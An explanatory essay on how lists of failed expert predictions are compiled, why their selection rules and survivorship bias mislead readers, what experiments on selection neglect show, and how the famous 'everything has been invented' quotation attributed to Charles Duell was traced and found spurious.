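# Lists of failed expert predictions: how they are selected and what they show

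## What lists of failed predictions are and what they are used to argue

A list of failed predictions collects statements by eminent or well-placed people who ruled out something that later happened. Irving Fisher, professor of economics at Yale, said on October 17, 1929 that stocks had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau", and the market crashed within two weeks. Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in 1933 that anyone looking to the transformation of the atom for a source of power was "talking moonshine". The first nuclear chain reaction took place in Chicago nine years later. These lists regularly quote Lord Kelvin, president of the Royal Society, as saying in 1895 that "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", although there is no known authentic source for those words, according to the reference website Today in Science History.

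Two books collect large numbers of these statements. Chris Morgan and David Langford's *Facts and Fallacies* (1981) sorts its quotations into 25 chapters, from The Arts to Zymurgy, and mixes predictions with plain errors of fact, such as Aristotle's belief that birds never urinate. TIME, in *Look It Up*, praised Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky's *The Experts Speak* (1984) as "irreverent, unfair and subversive". The enlarged 1998 edition from Penguin Random House has 480 pages and, by the publisher's count, a couple of thousand examples. The web lists are much shorter and overlap heavily. Don Boudreaux's *Some Prognostications* has about two dozen entries, several of which appear word for word on a page that Neikirk, of the University of Texas, keeps for his microelectronics group. Another university page, *Bad Tech Predictions*, has the heading "Spectacularly incorrect predictions made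 by smart(?) people".

Many of the entries on these lists have little to do with science. Decca's rejection of the Beatles, for example, was a bad commercial bet. The entries that matter most in serious arguments are impossibility claims, which are statements that something cannot be done, or will not be done within a stated or implied long period.

### The argument in three strengths

The compilers mostly wanted to amuse, but readers, and sometimes the compilers, also draw a conclusion from the lists about how far to trust experts. There are three versions of this conclusion, from weak to strong, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

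The mildest claim these lists are used to support is that experts are sometimes wrong, and one authentic case is enough to prove it. The publisher's blurb for the first edition of *Facts and Fallacies* needs only this claim when it suggests looking more carefully at some of the "facts" that people accept today. Arthur C. Clarke gives a good example in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that astronomers could never learn the chemical make-up of the heavenly bodies. Astronomers then learned it with the spectroscope, an instrument that identifies elements from the light they emit or absorb. Clarke concludes that an unforeseen discovery may overcome an obstacle that no existing or foreseeable technique can, and he does not blame Comte for failing to imagine the instrument. The example is a sufficient reply, without any statistics, to someone who treats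 an expert's "never" as settling a question.

The next conclusion is that experts are often wrong. This is a claim about frequency, so it requires statistics. Boudreaux introduces his two dozen quotations as a "wonderful testament" against the idea that the economy would do better if "the experts" ran it. Directly after telling the Rutherford story, Clarke goes further and states what he calls Clarke's Law, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right, and one who says something is impossible is "very probably wrong". He was partly joking (in physics, he explains, "elderly" means over thirty). Still, the law is a claim about probability that he presents as a "fact of observation", and the observations in the chapter are a handful of denials that failed.

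The boldest conclusion drawn from these lists is that a particular expert who denies a particular claim should be discounted. Collins (2022) argues this way in *Provable Scientific Facts Mean More than Expert Opinions*. He believes that Johann Bessler, an inventor of the early eighteenth century, built a wheel that turned and did work without using energy. He opens with Kelvin on flying machines and adds that Darwin, Einstein, Pauling and others all made firm statements that proved mistaken. He then turns to Hermann von Helmholtz, who in 1847 set out the conservation of energy from the premise that perpetual motion is impossible. Since great scientists err, Collins reasons, Helmholtz's premise deserves no deference. Collins may be right about all these scientists, but the wheel still could not have worked, because conservation of energy has held up under more than a century and a half of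 measurement. Nothing Kelvin said about aeroplanes bears on that evidence. The same argument is common in medicine, where Orac (2017), in *The Galileo Gambit*, complains that quacks "love to invoke experts" whose predictions failed, as though the failure counted in favour of their own treatments.

The bold conclusion needs a reason to think that the new denial resembles the old one, and the old cases do not supply that reason by themselves. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb, for example, argued around 1900 that a flying machine able to carry a man was out of reach. *Historical Perspective*, a page on a website devoted to Bessler's wheel, sets out his reasoning fairly. Lift grows with wing area, and so with the square of a machine's size, while weight grows with volume, and so with the cube. Beyond some size the machine is too heavy for its wings, which is why small birds hover and ostriches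 stay on the ground. The page says the Wright brothers succeeded because they used principles then unknown to physics, a lesson that suits people who hope to find more such principles. Clarke draws the opposite lesson, arguing that the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print and Newcomb lacked the courage to face them. Anyone who wants to discount an expert's denial today has to show whether the expert is reasoning well from incomplete knowledge, ignoring available knowledge, or doing neither, and that means arguing about the subject itself.

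Critics of alarming predictions also use these lists. London (1999), in *The end of the world is not nigh*, presents a selection of "futurist howlers" from two centuries while arguing that pessimists about land, population and energy have been wrong. This method will discredit almost any group that has made enough predictions.

### Ord and Yudkowsky

Two writers on catastrophic risk use historical failures with more care. One is the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. Ord says the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction the morning after Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". He also recalls that Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and was running one four years later, and that Wilbur Wright predicted powered flight was at least fifty years away two years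 before he achieved it. The page for 80,000 Hours' interview with Ord, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, repeats the Fermi and Wright stories.

Ord accepts that confident dismissals by eminent scientists give people "reason to be sceptical of a technology". He denies that they give reason "to bet our lives against it", because "their track record just isn't good enough for that". His view is compatible with experts being right nearly all the time, since he objects only to relying entirely on their denials when a mistake could be fatal.

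Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) makes a stronger claim in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He writes that, historically, key technologies very often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to the scientists closest to the work. His examples include Wright's estimate that flight was fifty years away and Fermi's 90 percent confidence in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. He is arguing against delaying safety work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans across the whole range of intellectual tasks) until there is a clear sign that it is close.

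Yudkowsky also concedes, as compilers of lists seldom do, that people said powered flight was decades away when it really was. He argues that people say "fifty years" when they can't see how something could be done, and that this feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years off or two. On this view, the statement is uninformative, which is a different criticism from saying it is usually false.

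In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to both writers, Michael Aird (2020) agrees with Ord's conclusion and largely with Yudkowsky's, but doubts that the cases support them. Aird argues that even if every story were accurate, together they would prove that an expert's denial is no guarantee, but would give only some evidence that such denials are often mistaken. The four cases come from the whole history of technology forecasting, and Ord and Yudkowsky probably found them while looking for failures or remembered them because they were failures. Showing that a denial is "no guarantee" is enough for Ord's conclusion, but not for Yudkowsky's "very often".

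### One cell of four

Sorting every proposed technology by whether eminent people dismissed it and whether it arrived gives a table with four cells, which shows what the lists leave out. In an invented example, 100 technologies arrived, and eminent people had dismissed 30 of them. They had also dismissed another 970 ideas that never arrived.

| | Arrived | Never arrived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
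| Dismissed by eminent people | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Not dismissed | 70 | unknown | unknown |

In the first column, 30 of the 100 ideas that arrived had been dismissed, or 30 percent. In the first row, 30 of the 1,000 dismissed ideas arrived, or 3 percent. The first figure shows how often the inventors of successful technologies had their ideas dismissed. Someone who has just heard an eminent scientist call something impossible needs the second figure to judge how likely the scientist is to be wrong.

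A list of failed predictions draws only on the top left cell. In this invented world, a compiler who found every failed prediction would produce a book of 30 genuine entries about people who were right 97 percent of the time. If 10 dismissed ideas had never arrived, instead of 970, the eminent people would have been wrong in 30 cases out of 40, or 75 percent, but the compiler would have produced the same book. A reader could not tell from the book which of the two worlds it came from. For Clarke's "very probably wrong" to hold, the number of dismissed ideas that never arrived would have to be well under 30, and he does not count them.

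Statisticians have names for the parts of this problem. Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because of how they turned out, such as only predictions that failed. The compilers did this openly: Langford, in *4004 and All That*, asked readers to send him suitable absurdities, and Ralph Nader, in *Navasky's Satire*, passed on Navasky's request for "failed expertise". Survivorship bias is the error of treating the cases that remain after others have dropped out of view as if they were all the cases. It can occur without any compiler, since few people have a reason to remember who dismissed a machine that never worked. The denominator is all the predictions of the relevant kind, right and wrong, which in the first version of the example is the 1,000 dismissals. The base rate is the share of those predictions that turn out wrong, here 3 percent.

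Carl Sagan wrote about the kind of case in the top right cell in *Broca's Brain*. People laughed at Columbus, Fulton and the Wright brothers, he wrote, "But they also laughed at Bozo the clown." Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes* reproduces the passage.

The cell marked unknown also matters, because it determines whether a denial carries any information. It holds the ideas that nobody eminent dismissed and that came to nothing. If there were 930 of them, then 70 of the 1,000 undismissed ideas arrived, or 7 percent, against 3 percent of the dismissed ones, so the experts would be dismissing the worse prospects. If there were about 2,260, both groups would arrive at the same rate of 3 percent, and a denial would carry no information. This second case is close to what Yudkowsky describes, once "arrived" becomes "arrived within a few years". Whether he is right depends on how often experts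 say "decades" when the thing is decades away, compared with how often they say it when the thing is near. The Wright and Fermi stories are evidence only about the second rate.

Ord's conclusion barely changes at a base rate of 3 percent. A denial is then a good reason not to invest in a technology, but a poor reason to make no preparations against one that could kill everybody. In an exchange that Aird quotes from Ord's footnotes, the physicist Isidor Rabi made the same point to Fermi in 1939. When Fermi explained that by a "remote possibility" he meant about ten percent, Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

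The right-hand column is never quite final, because an idea that has not arrived may arrive next year. An event can refute an open-ended claim that something is impossible, but no event can fully confirm it. The 970 would be better described as dismissed ideas that have not arrived yet.

### Why readers confuse the two percentages

The 30 percent and the 3 percent have the same numerator, the same 30 technologies, and are hard to tell apart in ordinary English. It is easy to mistake "experts dismissed 30 percent of the technologies that succeeded" for "experts are wrong 30 percent of the time when they dismiss something". Psychologists have studied this error under several names. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* lists four, including the inverse fallacy, which is judging the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence by the probability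 of the evidence given the hypothesis. Lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy, though *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* notes that defenders, judges and journalists commit it just as often.

A standard demonstration is the cab problem, which *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* uses as an example of a puzzle with the same fourfold structure. In a city where 85 percent of the cabs are green and 15 percent are blue, a witness to a night-time accident says that the cab involved was blue. Tests show that the witness names either colour correctly 80 percent of the time. The probability that the cab was blue is about 41 percent. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue, so only 12 of the 29 cabs called blue are blue. It is tempting to answer 80 percent because the 17 green cabs are easy to overlook,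 just as the reader of a list overlooks the 970.

People also tend to focus on the top left cell, where a feature and a striking outcome occur together. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, cite earlier work on this "cell-A bias". They tested whether people are swayed by examples they know to be hand-picked. Participants saw five start-ups that had each reached a value of over a billion dollars. For each company, one group saw the name of a founder who had graduated from college, and another group saw the name of a founder who had dropped out. Everyone then bet, with a dollar at stake, on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout, drawn from a representative database, had founded such a company.

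Of those who had seen graduates, 87 percent bet on the graduate, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen dropouts and 47 percent of a third group that saw no examples. The analysis covered only the 1,317 people whose answers to earlier questions showed they understood that the examples were one-sided, and most of them were at least fairly confident in their bets. The study was about founders, not forecasters, and Lifchits and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a choice between two options may have enlarged the effect. On the other hand, they gave participants only five names and an explicit warning, while a popular book tells stories and usually gives no warning.

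Cases chosen by outcome can still be used properly. Lifchits and colleagues point to a statistical method for rare events, in which researchers collect as many of the striking cases as they can, add a random sample of the unremarkable ones, and correct for the imbalance. Applied to impossibility claims, the method would compare the famous failures with a random sample of dismissals that nobody has had reason to quote since. Readers of a list containing only failures have to supply that second sample from memory, and correct dismissals are the ones they are least likely to remember.

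## Finding out how a list was put together

A list of failures fills only one cell of the fourfold table, so the practical place to start is its selection rule, the test that decides which predictions get in. Some compilers state their rule, but more often a reader has to infer it from the title, the preface, the compiler's requests for material and the entries. Writing the rule down in one sentence usually makes it obvious which predictions could never have been included.

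### The rule behind *The Experts Speak*

Cerf and Navasky's anthology is a good one to practise on because a record survives of how they gathered some of it. Navasky was starting an "Institute of Expertology" to write the book. He asked for failed predictions and supplied a few samples, and Nader passed the request on to readers. In one sample, Britain's Astronomer Royal calls space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, the year before Sputnik. In another, a Professor Erasmus Wilson expects electric light to disappear once the Paris Exhibition closes. In a third, Franklin Roosevelt doubts that aircraft could ever sink a fleet in battle. Because the request was for failures, a reader who remembered an astronomer correctly predicting satellites had no reason to write in.

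We can infer from this that the editors printed a statement if someone of standing made it, it turned out to be wrong, a contributor or researcher found it, and the editors thought it was funny. This rule excludes all correct predictions, however many the same person made.

The rule does not require a prediction. The publisher's description covers misunderstandings and "just plain lies" as well as forecasts, and the Penguin Random House book quotes Aristotle as calling the brain an organ of minor importance, which is a mistake about anatomy. The couple of thousand examples therefore can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the denominator would have to include everything that eminent people have asserted, on any subject, for more than two thousand years. The examples average less than one a year over that period.

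The compilers were writing satire, so none of this is a criticism of them. Navasky had edited *Monocle*, a magazine of political satire, in the early 1960s, and Nader presents the new project as a return to that work. The subtitle of the 1984 edition is *The Definitive Compendium of Authoritative Misinformation*. *Library Journal* called the enlarged Penguin Random House edition "Silly, but lots of fun". The Rumpus' *Wrong, Wrong, Wrong, Wrong* recommends the book to people who worry about being wrong, as a reminder that everyone is wrong at times, and the book is good evidence of that.

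A book of failed predictions can mislead readers who use it to decide whom to believe, because it contains only the forecasters' bad results. In *‘Experts speak’ a fun book*, a 1986 newspaper review of one such book, Gottlieb calls it "socially useful work" because citizens need some way of telling who is worth listening to, and a forecaster's results are one thing worth considering. He comes close to the objection about bad results when he discusses H. G. Wells, whom the book quotes as unable to imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew, and as expecting radio broadcasting to vanish. Gottlieb writes that it seems almost unfair to pick on Wells, since what set him apart was being "so willing" to predict.

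Suppose one writer makes 500 predictions and gets 5 percent of them wrong, while another makes 20 and gets half wrong. A compiler would find 25 errors by the first writer and ten by the second, so ranking them by number of entries would make the more accurate writer look worse.

### What drops out before the compiler starts

Even a compiler who didn't want to mock experts would be choosing from a biased set of predictions. Someone has to hold a view and state it publicly, the statement has to be preserved, events have to prove it right or wrong, and then someone has to notice it, find it ironic and put it in an anthology. Predictions are lost at every step, and correct ones are probably lost faster at most steps.

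A list of public statements leaves out the opinions that people keep to themselves, including many that seem too obvious to mention. Few scientists publish a denial of something that nobody is proposing. They issue denials when an inventor is raising money or a newspaper calls, so the ideas they deny in public tend to be at least somewhat plausible. Econlib (2005) made a similar point about the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored experts' forecasts of political and economic events. It argued that his results show that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but not that they are overconfident about the core findings of their fields. One commenter there added that the questions people want forecasts on are often hard by design.

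Predictions are lost if they were made in conversation, in unrecorded lectures or in the papers of people whom nobody thought important. Survival depends mostly on the speaker's fame, so right and wrong predictions should be lost at about the same rate. Anecdotes are an exception. In *The Experts Speak*, the film producer Irving Thalberg warns Louis B. Mayer off *Gone with the Wind* because "no Civil War picture ever made a nickel". If the film had flopped, few people would have had a reason to repeat the story.

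Events must then settle the prediction, which excludes vague predictions, predictions about distant dates, and open-ended denials that still hold. Nader's column recounts that the economist John Kenneth Galbraith begged Herman Kahn, a futurist who liked to predict situations many decades ahead, to "come back into this century so we can judge you". Events can permanently settle a claim that something is impossible only by proving it wrong, so this step favors wrong impossibility claims.

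Many more predictions are probably lost at the next stage, when someone has to notice how they turned out. Nader observes that the press reports experts' predictions widely and that "there is little follow-up later". Historians of a successful technology study its early years and find the people who doubted it. Few historians study technologies that failed, so the people who rightly doubted them are rarely noticed.

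Selecting for irony removes dull errors and nearly all the remaining correct predictions, since a scientist who correctly said that something would not work is not funny. Finally, the compiler cuts whatever the selection rule excludes and anything too long or too technical to quote in a line or two. Compilers also copy from one another, including false quotations, so an entry that has appeared in one book has a good chance of appearing in the next.

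### Which errors are quotable

Most errors never become famous. The ones that do tend to share certain features, and each feature distorts what a reader learns about experts.

The most obvious selection criterion is eminence. Gottlieb writes, "The more revered the predicter, the better the reading", and the examples in the review include Einstein, Edison, Gandhi and the columnist Walter Lippmann. Many obscure people must have doubted the phonograph, but compilers leave them out. A list made this way will consist mostly of eminent people even if they err less than anyone else, so it can't show that eminence makes people worse at prediction.

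Absolute wording also helps a prediction get onto a list. Wilson's remark on electric light is more amusing because he prefaced it with "without fear of contradiction". No one would laugh at a physicist who had given space travel a 20 percent chance in 1956. Lists therefore tend to leave out experts who hedged, which makes the profession look more dogmatic than it may have been. Some hedged predictions are still included. *Business Week* wrote in 1968 only that the Japanese car industry "isn't likely" to take a large share of the American market, but the book includes the prediction because the share became so large.

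Lists of failed predictions favour statements that were refuted quickly, because a shorter gap makes a better joke. Fisher said share prices had reached a permanently high plateau less than two weeks before they crashed. A *Wall Street Journal* editorial of 1995 said Bill Clinton would lose to any Republican "who doesn't drool on stage", and he won re-election the following year. This preference matters for Yudkowsky's claim that key technologies often seem decades away five years before they arrive. If a scientist says "not for fifty years" and the technology arrives two years later, the quotation becomes famous. If it arrives after thirty years, the prediction was still wrong, but nobody will bother to repeat it, and if it arrives after fifty, the prediction was right. Famous quotations will therefore cluster just before breakthroughs, whether or not experts' predictions are especially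 bad at that point.

Whether a failed prediction makes a list also depends on what became of the technology. According to Gottlieb's review, Edison dismissed the commercial value of the phonograph, the future of talking pictures and the staying power of radio. Those remarks are memorable because nearly everyone came to use all three. A chemist who wrongly denied that some minor industrial process would work made the same kind of error, but a general reader wouldn't recognize the process. So the entries also exaggerate how much is typically at stake when an expert is wrong.

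Lists do include some predictions that were too optimistic, such as another of Edison's, that his new battery would put petrol cars out of existence "in no time". But readers are less likely to recognise a machine that never arrived, so compilers who want a familiar object in the punchline will tend to prefer dismissals of inventions that later succeeded.

### Ten thousand predictions

An invented example shows how much these steps can change an error rate. Suppose experts hold 10,000 views of the form "this will not work", of which 400 are wrong and 9,600 are right, an error rate of 4 percent. The table shows in brackets what share of the wrong views and what share of the right ones pass each step.

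| Step (wrong surviving / right surviving) | Wrong left | Right left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | 400 | 9,600 | 4% |
| Stated publicly (50% / 25%) | 200 | 2,400 | 8% |
| Preserved (50% / 50%) | 100 | 1,200 | 8% |
| Settled by events (80% / 50%) | 80 | 600 | 12% |
| Noticed (50% / 10%) | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Found ironic (50% / 5%) | 20 | 3 | 87% |
| Anthologised (50% / 0%) | 10 | 0 | 100% |

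The experts were wrong once in 25 times, but the book contains only errors. Most of this difference arises before the compiler chooses anything. An honest editor who printed every prediction that people had noticed and found ironic would publish 20 wrong ones and three right ones, and might sincerely say they had tried to be fair.

The survival rates are guesses, and wrong views may not be twice as likely as right ones to reach the public. If 25 percent of each reach it, ten wrong views and three right ones remain just before the anthology, so 77 percent are wrong. The result depends much more on the noticing and irony steps, where the rates for wrong and right views differ most.

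The arithmetic is easier to follow as odds. The odds of wrong to right predictions start at 400 to 9,600, or 1 to 24. Each step multiplies those odds by the survival rate of the wrong predictions divided by that of the right ones. The multipliers, from statement to irony, are 2, 1, 1.6, 5 and 10, and their product is 160. The final odds are therefore 160 to 24, or 20 to 3, as in the table.

Someone who knew the multiplier could, in principle, work backwards from the predictions left at the point of irony to the experts' true error rate. If the experts had been wrong in only 0.4 percent of cases, the same steps would leave a set of predictions at that point of which 39 percent were wrong. If they had been wrong in 20 percent of cases, the figure would be about 98 percent. The last step removes this information, because every prediction in the finished book is wrong for all three groups of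 experts.

The number of entries does vary. With the same survival rates, the three groups would yield one, ten and 50 errors. But readers can use the number to judge the experts only if they know the size of the pool, here 10,000 predictions, and how thoroughly the compiler searched it. Otherwise, a long list may come from bad experts, a large pool or a diligent compiler.

### Whether readers correct for selection unaided

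How a list was selected would matter less if readers corrected for it themselves. In an early test in 1980, Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett gave people a story about a woman on welfare. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, they told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, others that she was atypical, and a control group nothing on the point. The story made attitudes to welfare less favourable, and according to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes* it did so whether or not readers believed the case was typical. But someone could accept that a case was rare and still think worse of a system that allowed it, so the change in attitudes doesn't show that readers misjudged how common such cases were.

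Enke (2020, *What You See Is All There Is*) removed that ambiguity by giving people a problem with a correct numerical answer. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess and, in most cases, hid those on the other side. Participants had to pass a test on this rule before they could start, and they earned money for accuracy.

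In one round, participants who had followed their first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. They could work out that the two hidden numbers were below 100, and numbers below 100 in this game average 70. Counting each hidden number as 70 lowers the estimate to 110. A control group of 38 people, who saw the same four numbers plus two 70s, gave a mean answer of 109.8. The 74 people who had to remember to account for the hidden numbers on their own gave a mean answer of 119.4, about halfway between the correct answer of 110 and the visible average of 130.

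That halfway figure averages together people who behaved differently. Enke scored every answer on a scale from 0, for a full correction, to 1, for ignoring the hidden numbers. Across three versions of the task with selected numbers, the best-fitting score was exactly 0 or 1 for 60 percent of participants. Few made a steady partial correction. Participants who had already done six rounds, and had seen the true answer after each, did no better.

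Enke's follow-up experiments suggest that most people can make the correction but don't think to. Nearly 80 percent of those he asked could give the right average for a set of numbers all above or all below 100. When he ran the original task again with 75 new people, the average score was 0.50, about the same as before. He gave another 72 people the same task with a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers they were not shown. Their average score was 0.30, and their median was 0.10, compared with 0.50 for both without the hint.

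He also made the visible numbers harder to add while leaving the hidden ones just as easy to infer. People then neglected the hidden ones more, apparently because the arithmetic took up their attention. A book of anecdotes involves no arithmetic, but it also occupies the reader with what is on the page.

A hint worked in Enke's experiment because his participants already knew the rule. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, tested people who didn't know the rule. Each participant had a virtual urn of red and blue balls, with an equal chance that 10, 40 or 60 percent were red. In each of ten rounds the computer drew five balls. It showed every red ball but, on average, only one in ten of the blue ones. Participants then guessed the share of red balls in the urn, and earned ten euros if one of their guesses, picked at random, was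 right.

Someone reading a list of failures is in nearly the same position, with the red balls representing errors. On average, a little over half of the balls on display will be red even if only 10 percent of those in the urn are. The figure rises to about 87 percent for an urn that is 40 percent red and about 94 percent for one that is 60 percent red. Anyone who takes the display at face value will therefore usually guess 60 percent when the urn is 40 or 60 percent red, and often even when it is 10 percent red.

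The experiment had three groups of 62 students, who differed only in what they knew about the display.

| What participants knew | Share of guesses at 60 percent red |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| That they saw only some of the balls | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden balls | 56.6% |

The right figure is about a third, and participants who knew the exact rule came very close to it. The general warning that some balls were missing made hardly any difference, and those who received it were just as confident in their guesses as those who knew the rule. Confidence rose as the rounds went on, even though many participants saw a run of almost entirely red balls, which an urn with at most 60 percent red was very unlikely to produce. The amount of inflation did not depend on the students' statistical background.

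Enke's participants knew the rule too, and many still made mistakes. The most likely reason for the difference is that choosing among three possible urns is easier than adjusting an average. López-Pérez and colleagues themselves limit their conclusion to easy inferences. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from other people's outcomes. The bias was worse when the others were more sophisticated.

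Older evidence suggests that people reason well when they can see how a sample came about. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, point out that nobody concludes a student is brilliant from an A+ in an exam where the lowest mark was an A−. People know about the other marks and take them into account. The researchers also found that training in statistics made people more likely to take a statistical approach to everyday problems. In the urn experiment, however, a statistical background gave no protection. Perhaps training helps only when people have enough information about the sample to apply it.

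These experiments were mostly games with balls and numbers, played for small sums, and the players had no prior opinions about the material. Readers of failed predictions often do have opinions about experts, which could make them more or less critical of a list. Still, the urn result suggests that telling readers a list is "selective" will do little, and that a precise statement of what could and could not enter the list is more useful because readers can calculate with it.

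### Questions to put to a list

The answers to a few questions will usually be enough to write the rule down.

- Could a correct prediction have got in? If the compiler asked for failures, howlers or bad predictions, the answer is no, and the proportion of errors on the list means nothing.
- Where did the compiler look? "Every forecast printed in this journal between 1950 and 1960" describes a pool that somebody else could search again. "Examples that readers sent in" does not.
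- Did the compiler choose the cases before or after the outcome was known?
- How many statements did the compiler read and leave out, and for what reasons?
- What happened to predictions that are still open? Leaving them out favours errors whenever the predictions say that something will never happen.
- Would the entry be there if a less famous person had said it, or if the technology had turned out to be unimportant?

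Many lists don't explain how their entries were chosen, so the entries themselves are the only evidence. One sign that predictions were chosen only because they failed is that they share no subject. The six quotations on Penguin Random House's page for *The Experts Speak* span 66 years and concern share prices, a film, a pop group, the car market, home computers and a presidential election. A search of a defined body of forecasts would not produce that collection.

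Another sign is that nobody on the list is ever right. People who predict for a living get some things right, so a compiler who went through one person's forecasts in order would find successes to report. Heavy overlap with older lists suggests that the compiler searched those lists instead of the original record. Very short quotations with no surrounding text suggest the same, since someone reading whole articles would find qualifications and mixed verdicts. Another sign is that the compiler reports how many errors were found but not how many statements were examined, as the publisher does with its "couple of thousand" examples. These signs are also worth looking for on websites that collect failed predictions about AI.

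## Checking that each quotation is genuine and was a forecast

Compilers who copy from older lists also copy the false quotations in them, so every entry needs checking before it counts as an expert's error. Five checks are enough for most entries, and doing them in this order saves work:

1. Find the earliest source for the words.
2. Read the text around them.
3. Ask whether the speaker sincerely meant them as a forecast.
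4. Work out what probability the speaker had in mind, and by what date.
5. Ask whether the forecast changed what happened.

If there is no good evidence that the speaker said the words, there is no point in checking whether they were a forecast. A genuine quotation may still have been a joke, a rhetorical flourish or an estimate of a ten percent chance. Such quotations usually still have some value as evidence, but less than they seemed to have.

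### The patent commissioner

One of the best-known entries is "Everything that can be invented has been invented", which compilers attribute to Charles H. Duell, head of the United States Patent Office, in 1899. In 1985 the TRW Corporation used it in full-page magazine advertisements with photographs of six people who had supposedly made bad predictions. In *A Patently False Patent Myth*, Samuel Sass (1989) describes trying to trace the quotation. Sass, a retired General Electric librarian, had looked into an older version of the story years before and was certain that the quotation was false.

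Sass asked TRW for the original source, but the advertising manager referred him instead to two books, *The Experts Speak* and *Facts and Fallacies*. In the first, Cerf and Navasky printed the sentence as part of Duell's 1899 report to President McKinley and cited page 64 of the second, older book. But Morgan and Langford neither named Duell nor mentioned a report. They wrote that "the director" of the Patent Office had urged McKinley to abolish the office, and the director's own post with it, and they gave no source. Sass wrote to Navasky to ask where and when Duell had made the statement, but received no reply.

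Duell's report for 1899 is only a few pages long, and Sass found the opposite attitude in it. Duell reported that the number of patents had grown from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899, with an increase of about 3,000 in the last year. He quoted McKinley on the country's need to turn to invention, and he asked Congress to improve the patent system. The blog Conversable Economist later checked the report online and confirmed that the famous sentence isn't in it.

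An "1899 report" could also mean the report on 1898, which came out early in 1899. Scientific American's *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Patents 1899* reported that filings had fallen by 12,456 in a year, which might have encouraged pessimism. But the magazine attributed the fall to the war, and Duell pressed for more room because the office's needs were growing. Barry Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented* reproduces a 1902 passage in which Duell said that all earlier advances would look "totally insignificant" beside those of the new century.

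The Duell quotation should be removed from the list, although nobody can prove that he never said it. Everything he is known to have written on the subject suggests he thought otherwise, and the only sources for the quotation are books and newspapers that cite each other or cite nothing.

### How the story grew

Sass knew that Eber Jeffery had already investigated the legend for a government records project and published his results in 1940. Jeffery found no evidence that anyone at the Patent Office had ever resigned because there was nothing left to invent, but he did find a possible origin for the legend in the report for 1843 by Henry Ellsworth, an earlier commissioner. Ellsworth told Congress that the arts were advancing so fast that it was hard to believe, and that this seemed to foretell "that period when human improvement must end".

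Out of context, Ellsworth's sentence looks like a prediction. Time magazine read it as one and added that many of his contemporaries agreed with him that science was nearly finished. *Saw end to invention*, an old newspaper item, was more careful. It conceded that nobody could authenticate the story of the resignation, but offered Ellsworth's sentence as the closest thing to it.

Ellsworth's sentence is genuine, but the rest of his report rules out reading it as a literal forecast. According to Conversable Economist, he asked Congress for more equipment and for additions to the Patent Office building, which he would hardly have done if he thought invention was about to stop. He expected progress in telegraphs, railways, medicine, sugar refining, textiles, iron and farming. Jeffery concluded that the sentence was a rhetorical flourish about the speed of progress. Ellsworth did resign in 1845,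 but he gave the pressure of private affairs as his reason.

Popik and Garson O'Toole, who runs the website Quote Investigator, have since looked for early printings of the legend. In *Anecdote Origin*, O'Toole (2023) reports that the earliest strong match he could find dates from 1883, in the New York journal *The Electrician*. The printings that Popik, O'Toole and Sass found, put in date order, show how the story changed.

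| Printed | Who supposedly said it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1883 | A principal examiner, about 1843 | He resigned and took up portrait painting |
| 1899 | An office boy in a *Punch* joke | He told a caller that nobody needed to examine patents |
| 1920 | The writer of a letter dated 1833 | He resigned to look for other work |
| 1939 | A man at the Patent Office in 1883 | He resigned |
| 1957 | The director of the Patent Office in 1836 | He resigned and advised Congress to close the office |
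| 1976 | The director in 1899 | He urged McKinley to close the office |
| 1981 | The director in 1899 | He urged McKinley to abolish the office |
| 1984 | Charles H. Duell | He wrote it in his 1899 report |
| 1985 | Charles H. Duell | He said it to McKinley |

Over the century, the supposed speaker changes from an examiner to the head of the office, which fits these lists' general preference for eminent names. The *Punch* joke has the exact wording and year that later writers gave to Duell, and it may be the source of both, although the match could be a coincidence. The 1883 version is not good evidence that anything of the kind happened either. O'Toole points out that it appeared forty years after the supposed event and gives few details, and that Ellsworth, the commissioner at the time, was not a portrait painter.

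Even people who correct a story can introduce new errors. In retelling Sass's inquiry, Conversable Economist calls him Stephen instead of Samuel and places him at General Motors instead of General Electric. These mistakes are harmless, but they are a good reason to read Sass's own account.

### Why two books can count as one source

Writers can repeat Duell's sentence without checking it, so a reader who finds it in *The Experts Speak*, *Facts and Fallacies*, a newspaper and an advertisement might wrongly think that four sources have confirmed it.

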